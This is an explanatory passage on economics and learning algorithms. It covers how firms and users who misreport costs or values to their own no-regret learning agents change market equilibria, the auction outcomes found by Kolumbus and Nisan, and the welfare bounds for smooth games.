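A firm that understates its cost to its own agent makes that agent produce more, and the rival's agent learns to produce less. When both firms understate their costs, they reach an equilibrium where each earns 28% less than if both had been truthful, although customers pay less. The firms face something like a prisoner's dilemma in what they tell their agents, even though the agents are no-regret learners.

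These results hold for any no-regret rule, so a designer can't prevent misreporting just by requiring one. In a companion study of auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users preferred to report truthfully to their agents in first-price auctions but had reason to misreport in second-price auctions. The usual result is the opposite when people bid directly, and economists often recommend second-price auctions because bidding one's true value in them is always a best strategy.

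Misreporting also affects the guarantees for smooth games. An agent that learns from a false cost has no regret with respect to that cost, so the limit of 2.5 would apply to the costs users report, not the costs they bear.
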